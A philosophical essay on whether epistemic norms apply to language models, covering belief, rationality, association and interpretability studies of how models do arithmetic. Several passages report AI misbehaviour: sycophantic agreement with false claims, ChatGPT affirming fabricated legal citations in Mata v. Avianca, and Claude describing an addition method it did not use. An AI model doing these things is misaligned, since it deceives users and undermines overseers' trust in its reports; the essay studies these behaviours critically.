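# Which epistemic norms apply to language models as well as to humans

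## What an epistemic norm is and how a language model produces text

Epistemic norms are standards for forming, revising and reporting beliefs. For example, people should proportion their beliefs to the evidence and avoid contradicting themselves. Philosophers developed nearly all of these norms with humans in mind. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions and draw conclusions in ordinary prose, and people tend to judge their answers as they would a colleague's. Some epistemic norms may apply to models unchanged, while others may apply for a different reason or not at all.

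A mathematics teacher may tell a pupil to write out the working before giving the answer, and a user may give a chatbot the same instruction. In both cases the answer often improves. The teacher's reasons rest partly on facts about pupils, who can keep only a few intermediate results in mind and who catch slips when they reread their work. A model benefits at least partly because the text it has already written feeds into the computation of the next word. The justification of a norm is the reason why following it is better than breaking it, and that reason can include facts about the thinker. The same norm may therefore have different justifications for pupils and models. If a rule rests only on a limit of human memory, a system without that limit may have no reason to follow it.

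The example is part of a wider problem. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), language models often produce outputs that nobody can distinguish from human judgments, through a mechanism that is not a form of judgment. The claim about the mechanism is open to dispute, but the similarity of the outputs is enough to raise the question of which norms depend on the mechanism and which do not.

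### Epistemic norms

An epistemic norm is a standard for judging whether a belief, a change of belief, a piece of reasoning or an assertion is good or bad with respect to truth and evidence. A belief can therefore be beneficial and still be epistemically poor, as when a patient sleeps better because they overestimate their odds of recovery.

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that belief has no norms of its own. He grants that there are valid prescriptions about what to believe, but argues that they all derive from moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value. If he is right, one can still sort beliefs into true and false, or supported and unsupported, but the reason to care about these distinctions comes from those other values. For a language model, that reason would presumably be the interests of the people who rely on it.

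Some norms set a standard, while others give advice on how to reach one. "A belief is correct only if it is true" is a standard, but it is useless as an instruction because following it requires already knowing which beliefs are true. "Check a surprising figure against a second source" is advice. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) traces the advisory kind to the tradition of Francis Bacon, who sought to recommend proper methods for science, and contrasts it with work such as A. J. Ayer's, which explains knowledge partly as having a right to be sure.

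Confusing the two leads to bad objections. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, discusses the principle that one ought to believe whatever one's beliefs logically entail. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would then have to believe every theorem, including theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than the visible universe has protons. No human being could act on that, so the principle fails as advice. The length of the proofs is no objection to it as a standard, because a standard can measure how far a thinker falls short without being something the thinker can follow. (The principle has another fault that damages it in either role: someone whose beliefs entail an absurdity should usually give up one of those beliefs and not accept the absurdity.)

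Steinberger separates both roles from a third, the appraisal of thinkers for praise or blame. If a careful inquirer ends up with a false belief through bad luck, the belief falls short of the standard, but the inquirer is not to blame. This distinction is also useful for machines, because we can call a model's answer defective without deciding whether it makes sense to blame a model for anything.

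"Write out the working" is advice, and it is worth following only if it brings a particular thinker closer to a standard, here a correct answer. Advice is therefore likely to transfer from people to models less reliably than standards do. But standards also need justification, which may itself contain assumptions about people.

Another distinction is between norms that require beliefs to fit together and norms that require evidence to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the first kind with a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. One can tell that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything about her cooking. Belief in astrology violates the second kind of norm, because an astrologer's beliefs may fit together but the available evidence does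 not support them. So does the belief of a baseball fan who honestly overestimates how strongly the evidence favours her team, though none of her beliefs conflict.

Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this division is. Some hold that incoherence is bad only because evidence can never support both a proposition and its negation, so anyone who believes both must have misjudged the evidence. Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons?* defends the opposing view that coherence and reasonableness are distinct forms of rationality. Whichever side is right, the division matters in practice for testing language models. A tester can find a contradiction by comparing two answers, but judging whether an answer respects the evidence requires knowing what evidence the model had. It is far from clear what should count as evidence for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

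Norms also differ in whether they apply to outputs, internal states or processes. "Do not assert what you do not know" applies to outputs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists a version of it among the most prominent proposals about assertion. "Do not hold contradictory beliefs" applies to internal states. "Do not believe something because you wish it were true" applies to a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in wishful thinking, the wish, the belief and the combination of the two need not be at fault. A picnicker may hope for sun and believe that it will be sunny, and the forecast may even support that belief, but it is still a fault to form the belief because of the hope.

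Output norms are the easiest to apply to a model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines obligations directly over pairs of questions and answers. A positive obligation commits a model that gives one answer to a particular answer to another question, and a negative obligation rules an answer out. For instance, a model that answers "Paris" to one question may not answer "Portugal" or "Venezuela" when a related question asks for the country. A positive obligation normally creates negative ones, since a commitment to France excludes every other country, but an answer can also rule out one alternative without settling which of the rest is right.

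Applying norms to a language model's outputs doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the model. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues for explicit norms on how AI systems handle sources and evidence. It applies these norms to observable behaviour, such as how a system expresses confidence, and treats whether the system really has beliefs as a separate question. A limitation of this approach is that two systems with identical outputs satisfy the same output norms, even if one reached its answers by sound reasoning and the other by a method that will fail on the next question.

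### How a language model produces text

Norms on states and processes cannot be applied to a model without some idea of what its states and processes are. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of the basic design. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one:

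P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the candidate for position i, and the terms after the bar are the tokens that precede it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" will probably receive the highest value. To generate text, a program selects one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. Without any change to the model, the program draws "yes" 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 67% at temperature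 2, and about 94% at temperature 0.5. Because of sampling, a user who asks the same question twice may get "yes" and then "no". Anyone who applies a norm against contradiction therefore has to decide whether it governs the individual answers or the probabilities behind them.

Those probabilities come from an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on every connection. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers then revise these lists using an operation called attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's list and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was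 easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The lists from the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

Training sets the model's weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error in its predictions of the next token, over a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions if a page containing that question would usually continue that way. Because this training favours accurate prediction of the text, whether or not the text is true, the model also learns to predict errors that are common in its source text.

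Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant. Developers first train the model on example prompts paired with suitable responses. They then have people rank its answers and adjust its weights to favour the kinds of answers people prefer, aiming for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The finished chatbot's weights reflect at least two targets, predicting text and producing answers people prefer, and these can conflict.

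A network trained to predict tokens might become good at predicting the next line of a calculation by learning to calculate. Whether a given network has done so must be tested by experiment, because the training objective alone does not settle it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason or represent anything. This inference treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does, and it also overlooks post-training.

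The context is the text available to the model when it computes the next token. In a chatbot, it usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written in the exchange. Post-training also teaches many recent models to write a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before the final answer. The model produces this reasoning in the same way as any other output, and it becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. A chain of thought resembles the pupil's page of working, but Millière and Buckner stress that the written steps may have much less to do with the model's answer than they appear to, whereas each step in a proof that a person writes out is a key part of the input to the next.

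In ordinary use, a conversation adds to a language model's context but does not change its weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction can affect later answers as long as it remains in the context, but a new conversation starts from the same weights. Products that appear to remember their users generally store notes elsewhere and insert them into the context. Developers can also change the weights later, by further training or direct editing. A person who is corrected may still have a changed mind the next day, but a model carries the correction into a new conversation only if someone supplies it again or changes the weights.

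### Arational and irrational

A language model that contradicts itself might be breaking norms of rationality, as a person would be, or those norms might not apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case irrational and the second arational. A toaster is arational, while a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational.

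Good performance does not show that a system is subject to norms of rationality. A pocket calculator gives consistent answers to sums, but few people would call it rational for that. Hofweber and colleagues therefore first ask whether a model has internal states, such as beliefs, that could be subject to these norms, and whether the norms do apply to those states. It makes sense to ask how well the model complies only after answering these questions.

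An arational system can still fail to meet a standard for its outputs. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is inaccurate, which is a good reason to replace it, but it isn't irrational. To be irrational, a system must have beliefs as well as bad outputs, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed.

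## Whether a language model can be subject to epistemic norms at all

The quickest argument that language models have beliefs is that they know things. ChatGPT reliably names Paris as the capital of France, so it seems to know this, and nearly all philosophers accept that whoever knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues find this argument too simple. People can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model might likewise carry information its users can learn from, without itself believing any of it. A better argument has to explain what makes a state a belief rather than just a carrier of information.

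### Truth as the aim of belief

Hofweber and colleagues begin with the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, although the thing imagined is false. Someone who falsely believes it has made one, even if the belief brings more confidence in the kitchen. Falsehood alone makes a belief defective, which philosophers often express by saying that belief aims at truth. On this view a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, meaning what the state has to achieve in order to do its job. (Papineau, who denies that belief has any norms of its own, would reject the argument here.)

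The next premise concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a base model's internal states represent the world. The model may build a world model, an internal picture of the people and things the text is about, because this is an efficient way to predict the text. But the picture need not be accurate. Suppose that most of the training text repeats the legend that Napoleon was unusually short. A state that represents him as short improves the predictions, and training does not penalize it for being false. The standard for such states is success in prediction, so they are not beliefs. A base model therefore has no beliefs for the norms to apply to, which makes it arational.

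This conclusion covers only models whose sole job is to predict text, and developers can give a model another job. They can have human raters reward truthful answers in post-training, connect the model to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or choose its training text because it is true. If the text merely happens to be true, the job of the model's states is still just to predict it.

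Under that last condition, two models with the same weights and the same answers could differ in whether they can have beliefs. This would happen if two developers trained identical networks on the same encyclopaedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. The result is strange but not absurd. Millière and Buckner explain that many theories tie what a state represents to its function, which can come from a history of selection or, in some artificial systems, from the designers' intentions. If such theories are right, nobody can find out whether epistemic norms apply to a model by examining the model alone.

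Having accuracy as an aim is also not enough for belief, since thermometers have that aim and believe nothing. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they treat truth as a minimal requirement and conclude only that suitably trained models "might well have beliefs". Their argument removes one reason for denying that models have beliefs but doesn't show that any model has them.

Other accounts of belief don't require it to have an aim. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarize, start from the fact that people routinely and literally describe chatbots as answering questions. They argue that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the description also justifies attributing them to the chatbot. On this account, a base model that answered questions well enough might qualify too. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter test, on which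 a belief-like state must track the truth, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model does. Current methods of reading a model's states do not meet this test. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and the classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A model could still have beliefs that current methods fail to detect.

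### Raters, checkers and the truth

The case for post-trained models is weakest where it links reward to truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Training therefore reinforces any mistake the raters share. When what raters will accept differs from the truth, a state that tracks the former earns more reward than one that tracks the latter, so it is hard to see why the model's aim should be truth rather than approval.

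Teachers also reward children for giving answers the teachers believe, and we do not conclude that a child's beliefs aim only at the teacher's approval. But unlike a model that handles only text, a child can look at the world. Hofweber and colleagues point out that even looking might connect a thinker only to how things appear, which is an old problem about human minds. If the gap between appearance and reality kept a thinker from aiming at truth, people would have no beliefs either.

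Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's argument that training on human preferences selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate outputs. This is plausible when a rater looks up the date of a battle before scoring an answer. Such a rater serves to detect truth, even if they sometimes make mistakes. But if the rater prefers whichever answer sounds more confident, the training selects for sounding confident. So the argument's premise may hold for only some rounds of a model's post-training.

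Some post-training uses automatic checks instead of raters' opinions. A program can check a model's answer to a sum against the known result, or run the model's code against a set of tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that developers can train an agent to be truthful about anything they can observe by rewarding true answers and punishing false ones. The reward then depends on the facts, except when the answer key is wrong or a faulty program passes the tests.

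This restores the link between reward and truth, but only for questions with checkable answers. Most questions about history, medicine or other people's motives don't have such answers, and an aim that a model acquires from arithmetic problems may not carry over to them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* warns that an agent trained to give true answers may still behave dishonestly in situations unlike those in its training.

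Checking a model's answers also does not verify its internal states. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, but honest only if it matches what the agent believes, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* stresses that rewarding truthfulness does not guarantee honesty. If a clock runs five minutes fast and its owner always subtracts five minutes, the owner tells the time correctly even though the clock is wrong. A network could similarly contain a false state that a later layer corrects, and training on checked answers would leave both the false state and the correction in place.

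This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because they use the same reasoning against base models. They argue that a false world model does everything it is supposed to do if it helps to predict text. By the same reasoning, a false internal state does too if it helps to produce true answers. They could reply that states normally contribute to true answers by being true. But an accurate picture of the world normally helps to predict text as well, so someone who thinks base models have beliefs could make the same reply. The two kinds of model therefore seem to differ more in degree. Where a falsehood is common in the training text, prediction favours it, whereas training on checked answers favours the truth.

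### Bad inferences and mere associations

A different challenge is that language models may not think at all. *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (Stoljar and Zhang, 2024) argues that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, and also that if it thinks, it is not rational. If both claims are true, ChatGPT does not think.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the details of Stoljar and Zhang's argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. A rational thinker makes mostly correct inferences, meaning inferences whose premises entail or support the conclusion. ChatGPT would fail this test because its premises would concern words, such as the fact that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", while its conclusions would concern France. Stoljar and Zhang allow that its conclusions might concern words too, but then it would reason correctly only about words. They intend the claim that thinkers are rational as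 a generalization that leaves room for ordinary human bias. But if a supposed thinker never once responded correctly to evidence, they say, it would be better to conclude that it is not a thinker than to accept such extreme irrationality.

The claim that ChatGPT would not be rational is open to doubt. People who write about the capital of France mostly know which city it is, so the pattern in their sentences is good evidence about France. Historians often reason in a similar way from words in documents to events. The claim also assumes that a model's internal states concern only words, but the fact that it was trained on text does not settle whether they do. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from its internal activity. When they altered one square in that internal record,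 the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that this model relies on many local rules rather than one consistent method, but the rules still seem to concern the board.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the other claim, that a thinking model would have to be rational. They argue that an irrational model would make bad inferences, and since even a bad inference is a form of thinking, the model would be a thinker. A mathematics teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference. The point holds on several theories of inference, including Buckner's, which says that an animal can infer by judging that a new case resembles earlier ones. His example is lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues add a storm that leaves the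 sand slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe. A lion that attacks and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference.

This reply shows that complying with a norm cannot be what makes a thinker subject to it, since nobody could then break a norm. But Stoljar and Zhang can agree that every bad inference is an inference and still deny that a system which never gets anything right is making inferences. Their argument is about when we have reason to attribute thought, and some success may be needed as evidence that a system thinks at all.

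Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if models think, they probably only associate ideas and do not make inferences. In an association, one thought sets off another because of a stored link between them. Thinking of a mango, for example, may bring fruit to mind. Reasoning neither supports this step nor does much to undo it. In an example Gottlieb and colleagues borrow from Mandelbaum, someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and afterwards feels sick at the smell of it. Learning that poison caused the vomiting does not remove the nausea.

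Psychologists know of two procedures that weaken associations. In extinction, for example, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell hears it many times without getting food, until it stops salivating. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the behaviour, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, a mental transition is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it.

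They apply the test to the ways people change a model's behaviour. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will complete "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, weakens the link, and they count this as extinction. When raters give low scores to a reply such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it, and they count this as counterconditioning. They exclude changes to the temperature setting, which affect the output without targeting any particular transition, just as they would exclude an electrode in a person's brain.

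Finally, Gottlieb and colleagues deny that conversation rationally persuades a model, although it looks a lot like giving reasons. A user who tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, for example, has given it a good reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. But they argue that a reason can persuade a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and conversation does not change the weights, so the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it. They admit that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its context, is a hard case. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning and does not look much like association, but maintain that it isn't rational persuasion, because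 the weights stay fixed.

The claim that only a change of weights could give a model a new belief is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. Weights are a natural place for standing beliefs, but a passing judgement could exist in the network's activations, the numbers it computes from the current context. Someone with severe amnesia can hear an objection, see that it is a good one, withdraw a claim and forget the whole exchange ten minutes later. It would be odd to deny that the objection persuaded them. A model that changes its answer for the rest of a conversation is comparable.

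The lutefisk example also counts against them. The nausea was classed as an association because information made no difference to it. But telling a model that Baltimore is in Maryland can change its answer at once, with no repeated trials or reward.

They might reply that the user has only changed the input, and that the old transition is intact because the old answer can return in a new conversation. Even a calculator, they could add, gives a new result for a new input. But persuasion between people often works by adding information too. A woman who sees wet grass infers that it has rained, then drops the inference when she hears about the sprinkler. She still has the disposition to infer rain from wet grass, and will probably do so again next week.

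A better test would measure whether new information changes the model's answer because it bears on the question. An experimenter could give a model either a good reason or a bad one in nearly the same words, on subjects unlikely to appear in its training data. If good and bad reasons changed its answers equally, that would favour association or suggestibility, while a response only to good reasons would favour inference. The weights are fixed in either case, so we cannot use that fact to decide between these explanations.

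Treating training as conditioning has a similar problem. Developers train networks by making many small adjustments to the weights, whatever the networks compute. Even if a network had learned to apply a rule of logic to any subject matter, further training could weaken that ability, and on this test the change would look like extinction. Gottlieb and colleagues say that their thesis concerns mental processes and does not follow from the mere fact that a neural network consists of weighted links. But in practice, their test seems to count almost anything trained this way as associative.

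Looking at the computation itself is more informative. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 study as evidence that transformers do not bind variables, meaning that they do not attach values to symbols in the way formal reasoning requires. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues that points the other way. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to work out the values of variables in short programs in which one variable could take its value from another. The network relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but later developed a mechanism for following the chain of assignments. Unlike an association, this mechanism did not depend on the particular variables and values. The evidence on models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. They can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when the two conflict.

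Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, some epistemic norms would still apply to language models. They assume that a model's mental states represent the world, so a purely associative mind could still have false or contradictory beliefs. It would be exempt only from the norms on reasoning, because it would not reason.

### Grading a belief and holding someone responsible

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that systems built by optimization can follow rules but cannot respond to norms. A filter can enforce a rule that forbids a particular output, but a norm such as "do not assert without sufficient evidence" has to guide behaviour in situations nobody listed in advance. Sarma holds that to respond to a norm, a system must refuse to trade some boundaries off against other goals. It must also have a mechanism that halts its processing when it is about to cross one, without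 first calculating whether halting is worthwhile.

On this argument, training by reward excludes both, because it combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximizes its score will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A heavier penalty for inaccuracy only raises the number of points needed to outweigh it. Sarma sees the results in models that agree with a user's false statements, and in the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it confidently answered that they were.

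People also pursue goals and respond to incentives, so the argument might seem to exclude them too. Sarma replies that evolution selected human mental mechanisms for their effects on fitness, but those mechanisms follow their own rules without calculating fitness at every step. In a language model, Sarma claims, maximization determines every step. This is a poor description of a model in use. Reward shapes the weights during training, but the network need not calculate any reward when it later answers a question. Like an evolved brain, it uses whatever mechanisms the selection process produced. Determining whether any of them works as a firm boundary requires examining the trained network, because the training objective does not settle it. Sarma also accepts that outside observation can show that the required alarm is absent but never that it is present, even in people. The failures are evidence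 that models sometimes trade accuracy for approval, but they do not prove that no optimized system could do better.

Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a human witness. Both may produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", and we can check the recording for accuracy, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth. A small child who believes that the moon follows the family car differs from both. The child's belief is defective as a belief because it is false and rests on a misreading of the evidence, and a recording can't be defective in that way. But nobody blames the child, who is not yet able to do better.

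Steinberger distinguishes falling short of a standard from deserving blame. Judging a belief against a standard requires only that there be a belief. Holding the believer responsible also requires that the believer be able to respond to norms, because it assumes that they could have met the standard and may have to answer for failing to. If Sarma is right, language models are not responsible for what they assert, but they may still have beliefs that are false or badly supported.

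People are responsible for the consequences in any case. Sarma assigns that responsibility to those who design, deploy and operate the systems. The lawyers in *Mata* had to answer for their brief, but the criticism that ChatGPT's citations were fictitious still holds. Assertion is a harder case than belief, because a speaker invites others to rely on their word and owes them a correction if it is wrong. If a model cannot owe anybody anything, a company that offers its answers to the public would have to take on that duty.

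### Who the believer would be

If a language model has beliefs, something has to hold them. One candidate is the set of weights, which may serve many conversations at once. Another is a single running instance, meaning the weights together with the context of one conversation. A third is the character that appears in the conversation, such as the helpful assistant or a role the user requested.

Gottlieb and colleagues' argument about conversation depends on whether the believer is the underlying model or a running instance, though they mostly speak of the model and hope that nothing depends on the choice. If the believer is the set of weights, no conversation can change what it believes. But a running instance includes its context, so new information changes the believer, and the comparison with the amnesiac is apt.

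Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval physician, and the physician blames a fever on an excess of blood. The character's belief is false but reasonable given what such a physician would have read. The instance probably does not believe it, since it would give a modern explanation if the user ended the game. Its state is closer to imagining, and imagining something false is not a defect. The weights make both answers possible. If post-training supplies an aim of truth, that aim presumably applies to the assistant's answers and not to those of every character it can play.

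People's behaviour often shows what they believe. A man who says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it probably doesn't believe what he says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this check is missing for a model that only converses, because it has no other behaviour to compare with its statements. It is easy to catch such a model in a contradiction, but not obvious what evidence would show which statement it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by giving models decision problems and treating each answer as an imperfect measurement of an underlying belief. The probabilities that models state in words are relatively good measurements, especially in highly capable models. This supports looking for beliefs behind a model's individual answers, though decision problems are a small part of what people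 use models for.

What counts as a contradiction also depends on whether the believer is the weights or each instance. Suppose a model tells one user that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and tells another that it is not. If the weights are the believer, that believer has contradicted itself. But if each instance is a separate believer, the two disagree as two doctors might, and both may be coherent even though at least one is wrong about the medicine.

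## How different mechanisms can produce the same answer

A pupil, a pocket calculator and a chatbot can all answer that 36 plus 59 is 95. A norm that requires only true answers applies equally to all three. But the advice "check that you carried the one" makes sense only for something that carries, and we can't tell from the answer whether the chatbot does. Much of the advice people give about reasoning concerns method, so whether it suits a language model depends on how the model works.

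In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a system that processes information needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves and why that is the right problem, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Addition is the right problem partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier handles the goods. The procedure might work on decimal or binary digits, and the parts might be cogs or transistors.

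Two registers can therefore solve the same problem by different procedures. Epistemic norms can also depend on different levels. "Believe what is true" concerns the problem a thinker is trying to solve, while "write out the working" concerns the procedure. Advice to stop working when tired depends on the physical level, specifically on facts about brains.

### Adding 36 and 59

Pupils learn to do this sum in columns. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9 tens.

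In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognizable concept, such as "a number ending in 9". They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit, much like an entry in a memorized table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

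Like most pupils, the model has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers. But the paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe contain no carrying step. The model instead uses a rough estimate of the sum to get the tens digit right, which a pupil does by carrying.

Even a mistake might not reveal which method produced it. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and the model would also get 85 if its estimate were 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5. A teacher could tell the pupil to write the carried digit above the tens column, but this advice doesn't apply to a method that estimates, which has no carrying step.

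When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer exchange and found the same features as before, so the reply described a method the model had not used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to learn to do them internally without such guidance. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence about the method, and this problem extends well beyond arithmetic.

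The method may change when a user asks the model to show its working. Once the model has written "5, carry 1", those words are in its context and can affect the next step. The model might then fairly be described as doing column addition, and the advice about carrying might help. So a norm on procedure may apply to a model when it writes out its reasoning but not when it answers immediately.

The evidence for the two paths is indirect. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the researchers replaced part of the network with a component that is easier to interpret and traced the steps there. The replacement reproduces the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

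The researchers therefore also tested their account by altering features in the original model. One test used citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the model predicts 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active here too. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the table entry, including outside explicit sums.

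### Two ways to add around a clock

Researchers can study procedures more thoroughly in small networks that learn a single task. A common choice is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as it does on a clock face. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers and argued that small differences in design led the networks to learn different procedures.

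Both kinds of network represent a number *a* as a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle. In the procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the number at the resulting angle. In the Pizza procedure, it instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers *a* and *b*:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

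The pair of values on the right depends only on the sum *a* + *b* and determines a line through the centre of the circle. The midpoint lies on that line, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

The factor in front depends on the difference *a* − *b* and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum, so the Pizza procedure can't determine the sum from it. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a clock with 59 numbers, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell apart. The network reduces this problem by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a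 Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

Correct answers alone would not show which procedure a network uses, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the score each network gave to the correct answer. This score should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle if the network uses the Pizza procedure, but not if it uses the Clock procedure. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the distance matters a lot. The value was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other, which they took as evidence that the two networks use different procedures.

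McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. On their account, different groups of neurons each respond to a set of candidate answers that includes the correct one, and combining the groups singles it out. They compare this to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways without changing its basic steps.

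In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same disc-shaped pattern of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally from this training.

If they are right, these two networks are a poor example of different procedures, though the contrast between column addition and Claude's two paths remains. The dispute also shows that whether two systems use the same procedure can depend on how detailed the description is. The level of detail matters for norms on process too. "Check that you carried the one" depends on a detail of one method of addition, whereas "do not believe something because you wish it were true" could apply to any procedure that a wish might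 influence.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. People might count through the months or picture them in a ring. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, with each remainder stored as a position on a circle. For 17, those remainders are 1, 2 and 7. When the researchers altered the sum on these circles, the month in the model's answer changed to match. But they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, so the experiment may not show how the model works in ordinary use.

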